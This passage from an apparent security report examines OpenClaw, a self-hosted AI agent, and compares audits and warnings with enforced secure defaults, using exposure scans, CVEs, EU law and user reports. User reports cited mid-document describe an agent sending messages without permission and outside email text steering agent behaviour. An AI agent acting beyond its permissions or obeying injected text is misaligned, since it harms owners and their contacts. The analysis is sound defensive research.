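| Ajenti | Secure | 1,292 | 0 |

The four content management systems (Drupal, Grav, WordPress and Joomla) differ from the other 14 products because the first person to open the setup page chooses the administrator's password, so the site is vulnerable only until somebody finishes the setup. Among the other 14, every product that was insecure by default had at least 6.1 per cent of its hosts open, while each of the rest had no more than 3.9 per cent open.

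However, the five products that had always been secure by default still accounted for 1,134 of the open hosts, or 27 per cent. Most of these hosts ran Kubernetes or phpMyAdmin, which are so common that even a tiny share of installations set up carelessly amounts to hundreds of machines.

Two database tools in the table differ in whether administrators can allow logins without a password. phpMyAdmin blocks them unless the administrator turns on an option, and 0.21 per cent of its hosts were open. Adminer stopped allowing them altogether in 2018. Only 0.05 per cent of its hosts were open, and those three hosts were probably running old versions. The gap fits the idea that removing an insecure option protects more people than turning it off by default, but the two products may also have different users.

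### Why the products are not a fair experiment

Administrators were not randomly assigned to products. A company's cluster engineers may choose Kubernetes, while a researcher trying something out may choose Zeppelin, and the two groups would probably differ in how careful they are even if the products had the same defaults.

The percentages also depend on which installations the scan covered. It looked for Docker on port 2375, the conventional port for unencrypted connections, but not on 2376, the usual port for encrypted ones. Many well-protected installations would therefore be missing from the total of 893, and the true share of Docker hosts without authentication could be far below 73.6 per cent. The scan also cannot measure how many people installed a product and never exposed it.

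Comparing versions of one product avoids some of these problems. Jupyter Notebook began to generate a random password in December 2016. In 2021, very old versions made up less than 5 per cent of its visible installations but 80 per cent of the open ones. More than half of the very old installations were therefore open, compared with fewer than one in 100 of the others.

Karl and colleagues conclude that changing the default was effective but slow. The new default very likely helped, but their figures do not show how much. They report that most of the open notebooks ran versions released slightly after the change. These versions should have required a password, so the owners had probably turned the requirement off. People who never update may also be careless about passwords in general.

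We can learn even less from the scan about whether warnings work. Nomad's developers warned prominently that it was "not secure-by-default", yet its share of open hosts was almost the same as Hadoop's, for which the researchers found no warning. The shares were also close for GoCD, which had a warning, and Zeppelin, which did not. All eight visible Polynote installations were open despite a warning on the download page. But the warning may have persuaded other Polynote users to keep their installations off the internet, and the scan would not have counted those. Karl and colleagues therefore call the data on warnings inconclusive.

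### How long the open hosts stayed open

The researchers checked the 4,221 hosts every three hours for four weeks. About 10 per cent stopped being vulnerable within the first six hours. By the end, more than half were still vulnerable, 1,823 (43.2 per cent) were unreachable, and 139 (3.2 per cent) were online with the fault corrected.

The small number of repairs may understate what owners did, because putting a machine behind a firewall also made it unreachable. But many of the early repairs were to content management systems on which somebody had completed the setup, and an attacker can do that as easily as the owner and then control the site. The researchers also reported the vulnerable machines to cloud providers and some owners but do not say when, so the results from the four weeks may not show what owners would have done unprompted.

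Attackers acted faster than most owners. In June 2021, Karl and colleagues put all 18 applications online as honeypots, decoy machines that record attacks. Attackers compromised Hadoop in less than an hour, WordPress in about three hours and Docker in just under seven. Over four weeks, the honeypots recorded 2,195 attacks on seven of the applications. Most of the compromised machines the researchers examined were mining cryptocurrency for the attacker. One visitor to Jupyter Lab repeatedly tried to shut the server down and did nothing else, perhaps to protect it from malicious attackers.

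A secure default is in place when the program first starts, whereas a nightly audit could report an open gateway hours after an attacker had found it. Checks can also miss the fault. Of two leading commercial security scanners, one found five of 18 vulnerabilities and the other found three. The slower scan took so long that attackers compromised several honeypots before it finished.

### Compulsory two-factor login and blocked secrets

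Large online services offer clearer comparisons of behaviour before and after enforcement. In May 2022, GitHub reported that only about 16.5 per cent of its active users had turned on two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. From March 2023, the company made it compulsory for people who contribute code, one group at a time. Each group had 45 days to enrol and could then postpone for up to a week before losing normal access to the site. In April 2024, GitHub reported that about 95 per cent of the contributors who had received the requirement in 2023 had enrolled.

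The two percentages describe different groups, and regular contributors were probably more likely than other users to have two-factor login already. But this is unlikely to explain most of the rise from about one in six to nearly everyone. GitHub had offered two-factor login for years, so availability does not explain the rise either.

In 2021, Google turned on two-step verification automatically for more than 150 million people, and in February 2022 it reported that account compromises among them had fallen by half. Google had started with accounts whose owners could easily complete the extra step, and it gave no figures for a comparison group, so some of the fall could have other causes.

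Attempts to block leaked secrets have had a less obvious effect. Developers often publish code that contains passwords and API keys by mistake. GitHub's push protection scans code during an upload and stops the upload if it recognises a credential. The developer can remove the credential, or override the block and give a reason. GitHub began turning this on by default for uploads to public projects in February 2024.

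The total number of leaks still rose. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets, counted 23.8 million new leaks in public GitHub projects in 2024, 25 per cent more than in the previous year. The number might have been higher without the block, because developers were publishing more code. The block works best for credentials with a recognisable format, but GitGuardian classed 58 per cent of the leaks as generic, a category that includes ordinary passwords.

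GitHub can tell whether an account has two-factor login, but it has to guess whether a string of characters is a password. Similarly, OpenClaw's developers can write a check that reliably detects a missing gateway token, but a check for harmful plugin code has to guess. GitHub and Google can also apply a new rule to everyone because they run one current version of their service, whereas OpenClaw's developers can reach only owners who update.

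### How enforcement fails

A new secure default does not protect people who run older versions. OpenClaw's refusal to start without authentication does not help someone who follows Intel's guide and installs a release from May. In the internet-wide scan, only 101 of the 4,221 vulnerable servers (2.4 per cent) changed version during the four weeks.

Owners may also get around a rule that locks them out. After Jupyter Notebook introduced its password, many people reported that they could no longer open notebooks they had used for years. One question about this on Stack Overflow had over 80,000 views by the time of the study. The accepted answer gave instructions for removing the password completely, with a warning that the method was "very unsafe". A reader with a deadline would probably have copied the command, and the installation could then stay open for years even though its version was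 secure by default.

OpenClaw's developers had a similar experience when the release that introduced the plugin block also tightened the rules for pairing devices, and some programs on the owner's machine failed with "pairing-required" errors. The release of 2 April let local programs gain the necessary role without a prompt. Developers can avoid some of this trouble by adding the safer method before they block the old one, so that users don't need a workaround.

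In containers, OpenClaw's gateway listens on all interfaces by default instead of only on loopback. OpenClaw detects whether it is running in a container, and the list of environments it treats as containers can grow. In May 2026, a pre-release version added Fly Machines, a type of rented cloud machine, according to OpenClaw. If an owner had never set a binding on one of these machines, the gateway could start listening on all interfaces after an update, even though the owner had edited no files. It would still require authentication, but it would lose the added protection of listening only on loopback.

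The authentication rule requires only that a secret exist, so Dana's short token satisfies it. An owner who cannot start the gateway wants to get past the error, and a short password does that as well as a long one. The software could prevent this by always generating the secret itself. Karl and colleagues excluded two control panels, VestaCP and OmniDB, from their scan because both set or generate a password during installation and do not let the user omit it.

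Software flaws can also disable an enforced protection while every setting looks correct. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) describes one in OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.2. The gateway could skip the device check if a client presented a token, without checking that the token was valid. An attacker could therefore send an invented token and possibly gain the operator's powers.

In another flaw, OpenClaw's handler for BlueBubbles, a program that connects it to iMessage, treated every request from the local machine as authenticated. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) explains that strangers could therefore get past the webhook's password if they could reach a reverse proxy on the same machine. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-62193* (2026), some installation routes could also skip the policy that replaced the plugin scan, from version 2026.6.5 until the developers fixed the fault in 2026.6.9.

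These flaws are a reason to keep several protections in place, since any one of them may fail. A configuration audit would have found nothing wrong in any of these cases, so the flaws are not an argument for preferring warnings to enforcement.

### What European law will require

So far, OpenClaw's developers have been free to choose how strict their defaults are. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will limit that choice for some suppliers. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers who place software or connected devices on the EU market must supply them with a "secure by default configuration" where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. Users must also be able to reset the product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different terms for a product tailored to that customer.

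The Act does not cover developers who publish open-source software without commercial activity, or volunteers who contribute code to somebody else's project. A company that sells open-source software, or otherwise supplies it as part of its business, has all the duties of a manufacturer.

The Act also sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. They must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the requirement for secure defaults does not apply to them, and regulators cannot fine them under the Act.

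OpenClaw's position therefore depends on who publishes it and whether that publisher supplies it commercially. A company that sells a small computer with OpenClaw preinstalled is a simpler case, because it would be a manufacturer and would have to answer for the defaults, including those it inherited from the project. The Act does not specify whether an agent may run commands without approval, so the company would have to justify its default in its risk assessment.

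## What scans and user reports show about deployed agents

*Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, in data from July 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys found more than 54,000 OpenClaw control panels that accepted connections from anywhere. OpenClaw's guides advise owners to keep the gateway off the public internet, but the scan can't show how many owners ignored that advice, because it records only how a machine responds to an outside connection. The gateway may be open because of something the owner did, a software default, or a template from the hosting company.

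### How a scan recognises an agent

A scanner tries to connect to public internet addresses on one or more ports. If a web server answers, the scanner requests a page and stores the response. Researchers then search the stored responses for features of OpenClaw's control interface, such as its page title or icon.

The result depends heavily on which feature and which ports they choose. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), a report from the security company Hunt.io, describes several searches of one database in early February:

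| Feature matched | Ports searched | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Page title | All | 17,590 |
| Pattern of response headers | 18789 and 18791 | 8,260 |
| Names of script files | 18789 and 18791 | 8,164 |
| Fingerprint of the page's content | 18789 and 18791 | 6,801 to 6,839 |

Ports explain most of the gap. Only 47 per cent of the instances with a matching title used OpenClaw's default port, 18789, so a search of that port alone would have missed about half of them. Another 49 per cent used the standard web ports, 80 and 443, which suggests that their owners had put a reverse proxy in front of the gateway.

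In the same month, the security company SecurityScorecard found 24,034 instances by title and then 40,214 by icon, according to its report *Beyond the Hype*. The number of installations was also growing during the research, so the change of method does not explain the whole increase.

Title searches also go out of date when a project changes its name. On 31 January, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". This search would have missed panels with the OpenClaw name, which had first appeared online the day before.

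An internet scan would not find Dana, the invented owner whose gateway listens on the home network, because a home router normally blocks incoming connections. Scans also miss owners who connect through a private network, and probably many who use a tunnelling service. When Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses it found, 98.6 per cent belonged to hosting and cloud companies. The published counts therefore mostly cover agents on rented servers.

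Scans can also overcount agents. One installation may answer both directly and through a proxy, and some apparent agents are decoys. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight, Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on port 18789 and received the first probes within minutes. SecurityScorecard states that its matches are real deployments but does not explain how it excluded decoys.

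### Exposed, unauthenticated and vulnerable

An exposed gateway may still restrict access. Censys reports that most of the instances it saw in January required a token before a visitor could use them.

There appears to be no published internet-wide count of unauthenticated OpenClaw gateways, which let anyone in. To count them, researchers would have to test whether each gateway accepts a visitor without a token, which can mean using somebody else's computer without permission. Bitsight's researchers did not try to access any instance they did not control.

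Even that count would leave out gateways whose secret an attacker could guess almost at once, because a scan would class them as protected. Cruz set the token to the single letter "a" on a test installation, and OpenClaw accepted it.

A gateway is vulnerable if it runs a version with a known flaw, whether or not it requires a token. Researchers usually infer this from the version number or, for OpenClaw, from the product name on the page. Of 23,505 active panels in SecurityScorecard's February data, 39.5 per cent still had the name Clawdbot and 38.5 per cent Moltbot. OpenClaw fixed three serious flaws on 29 January, the day it adopted its current name, so the roughly 78 per cent of panels with older names probably lacked the fixes.

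SecurityScorecard's figures for vulnerable instances are lower and have changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that 63 per cent of deployments were vulnerable and that 12,812 instances let attackers run commands. SecurityScorecard's page now gives 35.4 per cent, which matches its updated count of 15,200 instances open to such attacks divided by 42,900 addresses. The same calculation with the original figures gives 45 per cent, so the 63 per cent probably included other kinds of flaw. The drop from 63 to 35.4 per cent therefore does not mean that owners installed updates.

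The page's count of instances that "correlate with prior breach activity" rose from 549 to 53,300 and now exceeds the number of addresses. SecurityScorecard explains that a match means the hosting organisation appears in records of earlier data breaches. For an agent on a large cloud provider, a match is very weak evidence that anyone has broken into the agent.

Hunt.io calls all of its roughly 17,500 matches vulnerable to one flaw, CVE-2026-25253, although nearly 9 per cent already had the OpenClaw name. It describes the flaw as a web address where any visitor can get stored keys. SecurityScorecard describes a malicious link that steals the owner's token, which agrees with MITRE's account of the one-click attack on loopback gateways. If SecurityScorecard and MITRE are right, a gateway can be vulnerable without being exposed, so a count of exposed gateways is a poor measure of how many owners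 the flaw endangered.

### The counts from January to July

The later figures in the table come from several sources. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reports SecurityScorecard's highest total. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) is a blog post based on a search of Censys's database. Pogorelec's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) summarises Censys's annual report.

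| Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 | Control panels | Pogorelec |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with either of the two older titles | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Different instances seen over 13 days, default port only | Cruz |
| 9 February | 40,214 | Icon matches, on 28,663 addresses | SecurityScorecard |
| 12 February | Over 135,000 | Instances | Constantinescu |
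| 31 March | 63,070 | Instances on four ports | CyberDesserts |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Control panels | Pogorelec |
| July | Over 54,000 | Control panels | Sabin |

The number of exposed OpenClaw gateways did rise in January. Censys's count grew from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, and Bitsight's daily scans also recorded a steep increase. But adoption was growing too, and nobody knows how many people had installed OpenClaw on any of these dates, so the counts cannot show whether the share of owners with an open gateway was rising or falling.

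The jump from 40,214 to over 135,000 is harder to explain, especially since Constantinescu says that both counts were reported on the same day. SecurityScorecard may have been counting instances in one figure and something closer to addresses in the other. On its page, the company links 53,300 instances to earlier breaches and says that these make up 33.8 per cent of the instances it checked. If both figures date from the same day, it had checked about 158,000 instances, but it lists only 42,900 addresses. This suggests that SecurityScorecard sometimes recorded several instances at one address, so the 135,000 should not be read as 135,000 owners.

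CyberDesserts compares the 135,000 with its own count of 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by 53 per cent in six weeks, as public scrutiny and repeated security warnings took effect. The comparison does not establish that exposure fell at all, because the two figures come from different scanners and the second covers only four ports. That restriction could explain why Censys counted 85,478 a week later, over a third more than CyberDesserts. If the conclusion were right, it would be the best evidence that warnings change what agent owners do.

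The decline of about 37 per cent, from 85,478 in April to just over 54,000 in July, is more credible because both figures come from Censys. Hinton (2026) writes in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* that another product had 113,926 servers, more than twice OpenClaw's total, which is consistent with the July figure.

However, Censys does revise its methods. In July, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reported a preliminary total of 294,000 addresses for 43 AI tools. The final report in October gave 267,915 for 44 tools, 9 per cent fewer despite covering one more tool. A revision of that size would not explain the whole fall in OpenClaw panels, but changes in how Censys recognises particular products may have altered their counts by more.

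If the fall is real, some owners may have moved the gateway back to loopback. Others may have lost interest and stopped paying for the server. The gateway stops responding to scans in both cases, so scan results can't distinguish them.

Second-hand figures deserve little trust. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, repeats a report of more than 500,000 exposed instances in late March, about eight times as many as the Censys search found on 31 March. Cruz also found that a widely shared map, supposedly of OpenClaw installations, showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

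### The dispute over the default binding

SecurityScorecard wrote that OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces "out of the box" and blamed this for the 40,000 exposed instances. Constantinescu repeated the claim. But Censys and OpenClaw's documentation say that the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine by default.

The code supports Censys, at least for early February. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a community review, examined version 2026.2.6-3. The gateway took its binding from the command that started it or, failing that, from the configuration file, and used loopback if neither set one. The Docker Compose file, which runs OpenClaw in a container, set the binding to the network instead. SecurityScorecard was therefore wrong about ordinary installations of that version, though not about those that used the Docker Compose file.

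The review clearly favors the project. It tests 59 security claims by outsiders and rates none of them as exploitable in the current code. Even so, anyone can check the line that sets the default, and the review does describe the container setting as a reasonable concern.

The evidence is less certain for the oldest versions. Most of the panels SecurityScorecard found predated the OpenClaw name, and according to the review, such versions may have been more permissive. Until the developers tightened the authentication check on 26 January, the gateway refused a network binding only if the owner had chosen no authentication, so it could apparently start if the owner had selected a token but never supplied one. That change concerned authentication, not the default binding, and there is no good evidence that the earliest ordinary installations listened on every interface.

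Cruz reports that setup in this period asked the user to choose between loopback, the local network and Tailscale. Users who answered that question chose their binding, whatever the program's default was.

OpenClaw's gateway is limited to loopback by default, so someone had to open it before it could be exposed. That might have been the owner, whoever wrote a container recipe, or a hosting company that sells servers with the agent already installed. If the gateway had been open by default, exposed owners might simply have accepted every setting. The remedy would then be a better default, and the exposure counts would not be evidence about warnings.

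SecurityScorecard found that a few hosting companies account for many of the instances, with 45 per cent on Alibaba Cloud, and suspects that many people reuse the same insecure deployment templates. Censys found at least 30 per cent on Alibaba Cloud but warned that its scanner's view of the internet probably influenced the result. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to Docker misconfiguration, cloud deployment or the user's explicit choice, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

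Suppose that *o* is the share of exposed gateways that the owner personally opened, and *w* the share of those owners who had already seen a warning about it. Then the share of exposed gateways whose owners went against a warning is

*o* × *w*.

With invented figures of 60 per cent for *o* and 40 per cent for *w*, the answer would be 24 per cent. The dispute over binding concerns *o*. No scan can measure *w*, because a gateway responds to visitors the same way whether or not its owner read any warnings. Scans also miss people who closed their gateway after seeing a warning.

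### How owners got past the obstacles

Cruz comes closest to describing how owners respond to OpenClaw's warnings and errors. Setup displayed a prominent security warning, but Cruz believes most users clicked through it to get the tool running. Many wanted to reach the agent from anywhere, so they rented a server and chose the network binding. When they opened the control page from their own computers, they got an error because the page did not use HTTPS and the browser could not prove the device's identity.

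The error message offered two safe solutions, setting up HTTPS through Tailscale or opening the page on the server itself. It then named a setting, `gateway.controlUi.allowInsecureAuth`, for people who "must stay on HTTP". According to Cruz, turning this on was one of the two most common workarounds. The owner still needed a token or password, but the gateway no longer checked the device.

The other way was to put a reverse proxy on the same server, which could leave the gateway of that period completely open.

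This account is plausible because, as with the locked Jupyter notebooks, people had a quick way past the error. Here it was in the error message, while the better solution required the owner to install and learn another program. But Cruz gives no figures for how many people chose each option, and Bitsight did not interview owners or observe them during setup. The article reports both the installation warning and the 30,000 exposed instances, but it does not link any particular exposed instance to a person who saw the warning.

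Scans show even less about sandboxing and command approval. Anthropic's figures on bypassed permission checks come from usage data, but OpenClaw's telemetry does not cover these settings.

### Model servers and other AI tools

Self-hosted agents are a small part of the AI software that people leave open to the internet. Censys counted 267,915 exposed servers in July, 63 per cent more than in October 2025. The total includes servers that run models, databases that supply them with documents, and gateways that pass requests to them. Exposure of LiteLLM, a gateway that gives programs access to many models through one connection, almost doubled over the nine months. Underhill notes that a break-in to a LiteLLM server could reveal the owner's keys for several model providers. Exposure of Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, grew by 169 per cent.

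Censys looked more closely at n8n, a program that automates tasks across different services and that many people now use to connect AI agents to their accounts. Censys could read the version on 89 per cent of the 113,926 exposed servers, and 76 per cent of those had at least one critical flaw. The median server was 103 releases behind the latest version, according to Hinton. That is only about four months of releases, because n8n publishes so often. About two thirds of the servers exposed n8n's own port without a proxy in front of it.

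The n8n figures show that running outdated software on an open server is common well beyond OpenClaw, so OpenClaw's wizard and documentation are unlikely to be the only cause. As with OpenClaw, the figures do not establish that anyone can break in. Some flaws can be exploited only under particular settings, although excluding those flaws barely changes the n8n result.

Censys followed the same servers running Cleo, a file-transfer program, over time. Before late October 2024, a median of 1.9 per cent of them moved to a newer version each month. After a critical flaw was announced, the rate rose to 38.4 per cent. After a second fix and reports of attacks, 63 per cent of the servers still online had upgraded by January.

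The administrators of these servers can act quickly. They may have responded more to the attacks and news coverage than to the wording of any notice, and the figures leave out servers that disappeared. Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software, showed no such surge. Administrators upgraded between 5 and 9 per cent of its exposed servers each month, and that rate changed little when a flaw was announced.

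For Cleo, Jenkins and two other products, the share of servers on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less in over two years. Pogorelec reports that these servers are probably abandoned. If some of the OpenClaw installations counted are forgotten experiments on rented servers, their owners will not see an audit, because they no longer open the program.

Tracking individual OpenClaw gateways in the same way would distinguish owners who repaired their gateways from new owners who started with a safer version. The published totals combine the two groups.

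### What owners report on Reddit and GitHub

Scans find exposed agents, while user reports can describe what happened to such agents. For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 posts about OpenClaw, published on 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might concern security, and people then read these and kept 162 that described a concrete problem. The researchers also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub project.

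Two people independently matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and a third resolved their disagreements. A report could receive several labels. The 342 reports produced 521:

| Category | Labels | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Open gateways, weak authentication, excessive permissions |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files visible to the wrong people |
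| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text that the agent treats as instructions |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Untrusted skills and plugins |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Unsafe bindings and public interfaces |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Loops that use up money or computing time |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

Some reports describe harm that no port scan could detect. One owner connected the agent to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages without permission. Another wrote that the agent repeated a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) in six hours.

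The table also suggests that a configuration audit can help with access problems, many of which involve settings that a program can read. An audit of settings would not detect a malicious email that changes the agent's behaviour, although a sandbox or a shorter list of tools can limit the damage.

The percentages describe labels on reports, so the 35 per cent in the first row is not the share of installations with an access problem. Nobody knows how many owners have had no trouble for each one who reported some, and people are more likely to post when something goes wrong or when a danger is in the news. One of the 162 posts mentions "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways", which sounds like a scan result the poster was passing on, not a description of their own machine.

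The labels also give Reddit more weight than GitHub. Reddit posts received about two labels each and GitHub issues about one, partly because a single post can list several dangers. Akhond and colleagues did not test whether anyone could exploit the problems, and their sources omit companies that handle incidents privately. They describe the results as a snapshot of reported concerns, not a representative measure of how common the problems are.

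The number of relevant posts is also uncertain. The researchers checked 500 posts that their filter had rejected and found no missed reports. The filter could still have a miss rate of 0.6 per cent, which would mean about 140 missed reports among the nearly 24,000 rejected posts, almost as many as the study kept. The researchers therefore call their counts lower bounds.

They also read the comments under the 162 posts and extracted 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer. The largest group, 27 per cent, recommended giving the agent fewer permissions, for example a GitHub token that can only propose changes. Seventeen per cent recommended isolating the agent in a container or virtual machine, and 14 per cent recommended monitoring its actions. Another 12 per cent concerned the choice of skills and plugins. Managing credentials, asking a person for approval and restricting network access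 made up about 10 per cent each.

Akhond and colleagues believe this advice is common because users are compensating for weak or missing protections, and they argue that developers should build those protections into the agent. Commenters recommend isolation and approval, which OpenClaw leaves off by default, and this fits that view. However, commenters would probably give much of the same advice about a product with strict defaults, because owners can still grant an agent more access than it needs.

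The suggestions also record only what people advise each other to do. Someone who recommends a container in a comment knows the advice but may not run OpenClaw in one, and the person with the problem may never have moved the agent there.

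## Comparing warnings with enforcement, setting by setting

An audit leads to a lasting repair only if six things happen in turn. A rule that the software enforces needs only two: the owner installs a version that contains the rule and does not override it. This gives enforcement an initial advantage, but the advantage varies by setting and disappears for some.

### Putting numbers on both approaches

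The share of risky setups that an audit permanently fixes is the product of the probabilities of the six steps, where each probability covers only the cases that passed the previous step. The values in the table are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for agent owners in general, but the values for understanding and repair are close to what the ten beginners achieved with Aegis4All.

| Step | Assumed value | Lasting repairs if this step alone were perfect |
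|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.30 | 39% |
| Detect | 0.90 | 13% |
| Notice | 0.80 | 14% |
| Understand | 0.70 | 17% |
| Repair | 0.85 | 14% |
| Stay repaired | 0.90 | 13% |

With all six steps at their assumed values, about 12 per cent of risky setups end up safe. Perfect wording would raise that to 17 per cent, while running the check automatically would raise it to 39 per cent. If developers perfected every step except running the check, the result would be 30 per cent, less than with automation alone.

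The 39 per cent estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that owners who would never have run the audit are as likely to act on its findings as those who would. If only half of these less interested owners understand a finding, and 60 per cent of those repair it, the overall estimate drops to about 25 per cent.

For enforcement, assume that 70 per cent of installations receive the new version and that 90 per cent of those keep the rule in place:

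0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63.

This is more than five times the result for an audit that owners must run themselves. An automatic audit would also have to reach owners through an update, so the fair comparison is with 0.70 × 0.39, or about 27 per cent.

### When advice would win

The 63 per cent figure assumes that the rule recognises every risky setup. If it recognises only a share *c*, enforcement makes *c* × 0.63 of them safe. The audit that owners run themselves does better than enforcement when *c* is below about 18 per cent, and an automatic audit in the same release does better below about 43 per cent. Low values of *c* are realistic. For example, OpenClaw's rule that a network-bound gateway must have a secret accepts the short token that Dana, the invented owner, uses for the gateway.

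With the other assumptions unchanged, the plain audit would also do better than enforcement if fewer than 13 per cent of installations updated or more than 83 per cent of owners overrode the rule. Widespread overriding is plausible where a rule blocks what people installed the agent to do.

Owners can have both audits and enforcement, but an audit would probably protect few of the setups that enforcement misses, since people who don't update or who have just disabled a protection are unlikely to look for security findings.

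### Why a share of setups is not a share of harm

The calculations count every risky setup equally, although some can do far more damage than others. In a hypothetical group of 100 installations, ten are on public servers and hold a company's credentials, with an expected loss of 50 units each. The other 90 are on home networks, with an expected loss of one unit each, so the total is 590 units.

An audit can prevent more harm than enforcement with fewer repairs if it reaches more public servers. Suppose an audit leads to repairs on 12 installations, six of them on public servers because the administrators there read security reports, and prevents 306 units of harm, or 52 per cent. Suppose enforcement repairs 63 installations, but only two on public servers because most of the others run old versions, and prevents 161 units, or 27 per cent.

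The opposite pattern is equally possible. Owners who read the emailed security reports about WordPress tended to fix the fault if they actively maintained their sites, and diligent owners may already have had less to lose from a single fault. There is no good evidence on which pattern holds for agents.

Some of the harm also falls on other people. A criminal who takes over an agent can use the machine to attack strangers or message the owner's contacts. Owners who weigh only their own losses will do too little about the faults that allow this, even if they fully understand them, which is one of the better arguments for enforcement.

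### The case for ignoring advice

Developers often treat an ignored warning as the user's failure. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ignoring security advice is often rational, because following it costs more than it saves. In this account, advice does more good than harm only if

ΔCost < Δ*p* × *H*,

where ΔCost is the effort of following the advice, Δ*p* is the resulting fall in the chance of becoming a victim, and *H* is the harm a victim suffers.

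Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it, but only the few who would have become victims benefit. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37 per cent of users a year, and assumed that each victim wasted ten hours sorting it out. That comes to 2.2 minutes a year for the average user. Someone who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as much. Advice that halved the risk would save the average user time only if it took less than about 0.18 seconds a day.

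Herley thought security experts miss this because they describe the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens. If 0.37 per cent of users are victims, a victim's loss is about 270 times the average user's loss. Experts also tend to treat users' time as if it had no value. Herley counted 51 security tips on one US government site, each leading to at least a page of text, and argued that people who cannot follow all the advice will choose for themselves which advice to ignore.

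Herley accepted that much security advice is beneficial if you ignore the effort of following it, and did not tell users to disregard it. Herley recommended finding out how often each attack succeeds, aiming advice at the people at risk, ranking it by importance and withdrawing it when it stops being useful. An agent audit already does some of this. OpenClaw's catalogue has more than twice as many entries as that list of tips, but owners see only the findings that match their own configuration, and OpenClaw recommends an order for dealing with them.

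Many agent repairs are also one-off tasks, unlike checking every web address. Suppose Dana needs 40 minutes to set up a private connection and close the gateway, and recovering from a break-in would take 20 hours. On average, the repair saves more time than it takes within a year if it lowers the chance of a break-in that year by more than 3.3 percentage points. Repairing a gateway without authentication on a public server would easily meet that threshold, since attackers compromised some of the decoys run by Karl and colleagues within hours. Dana's gateway is behind a home router and has at least a weak token, so the case for the repair is less clear.

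The nightly report is harder to justify. Reading it for 15 seconds a day would take Dana 91 minutes a year, and the report would need to lower the chance of a break-in by another 7.6 points to be worth that time. A message sent only when something changes would take her almost no time on most days.

### What people do when they know the odds

Herley's argument concerns costs and benefits across all users and does not show that individuals weigh them correctly. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested this in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities* with an imitation bank account that held up to $5 of real money. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk logged in over five days to earn or keep the money. They could turn on two-factor login, which took extra time.

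The site showed participants their chance of being hacked (1, 20 or 50 per cent) and how much of that risk two-factor login would remove (50 or 90 per cent). The researchers assigned these conditions randomly, and a nightly script emptied accounts according to the stated odds. The researchers counted a choice as rational if the participant had two-factor login on when it was worth more than the time it took, valued at $4.97 an hour, and off otherwise.

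In the first round, 48 per cent of the 125 participants chose rationally, as did 58 per cent of the 107 who returned for the second. Choosing at random would have given 50 per cent. The researchers emphasise that choices were better when the risk was higher, with 33 per cent choosing rationally at the lowest risk in the first round and 63 per cent at the highest. But two-factor login was never worthwhile at the lowest risk and always worthwhile at the highest, so about two thirds of people must have turned it on in both conditions. However, a regression across all conditions found that people told of a higher risk were more likely to turn it on.

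Experience seems to have helped. In the second round, the implied shares were 54 per cent at the lowest risk and 75 per cent at the highest. Even so, people's first-round choices predicted their second-round choices better than the stated risk did. If agent owners are equally reluctant to revisit a decision, their answers during setup matter more than the results of any later audit.

Redmiles and colleagues also estimated what two-factor login would be worth to 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers. If everyone used it, the group would lose about $126 a week, because the time spent on extra logins would be worth more than the protection. If only those with enough money at risk used it, the group would gain $96. The researchers chose the hacking risks arbitrarily, so the amounts are only illustrative. The estimates support Herley's objection to giving everyone the same advice, but they also show that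 advice can benefit users when it reaches those with enough at risk.

Agent owners are in a worse position than these participants because nobody can tell them their odds. Their losses may also be harder to recover. Herley noted that American banks refund most victims of online fraud, so users had little to gain from following security advice. An owner whose agent leaks private messages cannot get them back, and may have to dispute charges run up with a stolen key with the model provider.

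### What enforcement costs

A rule can also fail Herley's test by taking time from people who were never in danger. In Wu Long's *Security Gates With No Keys*, a user describes trying to install a community plugin, which OpenClaw refused because its scan found that the plugin could run shell commands. The documented override did not work. Such a plugin may need to run commands to do its job, in which case the scan correctly detected the capability but wrongly flagged it as dangerous.

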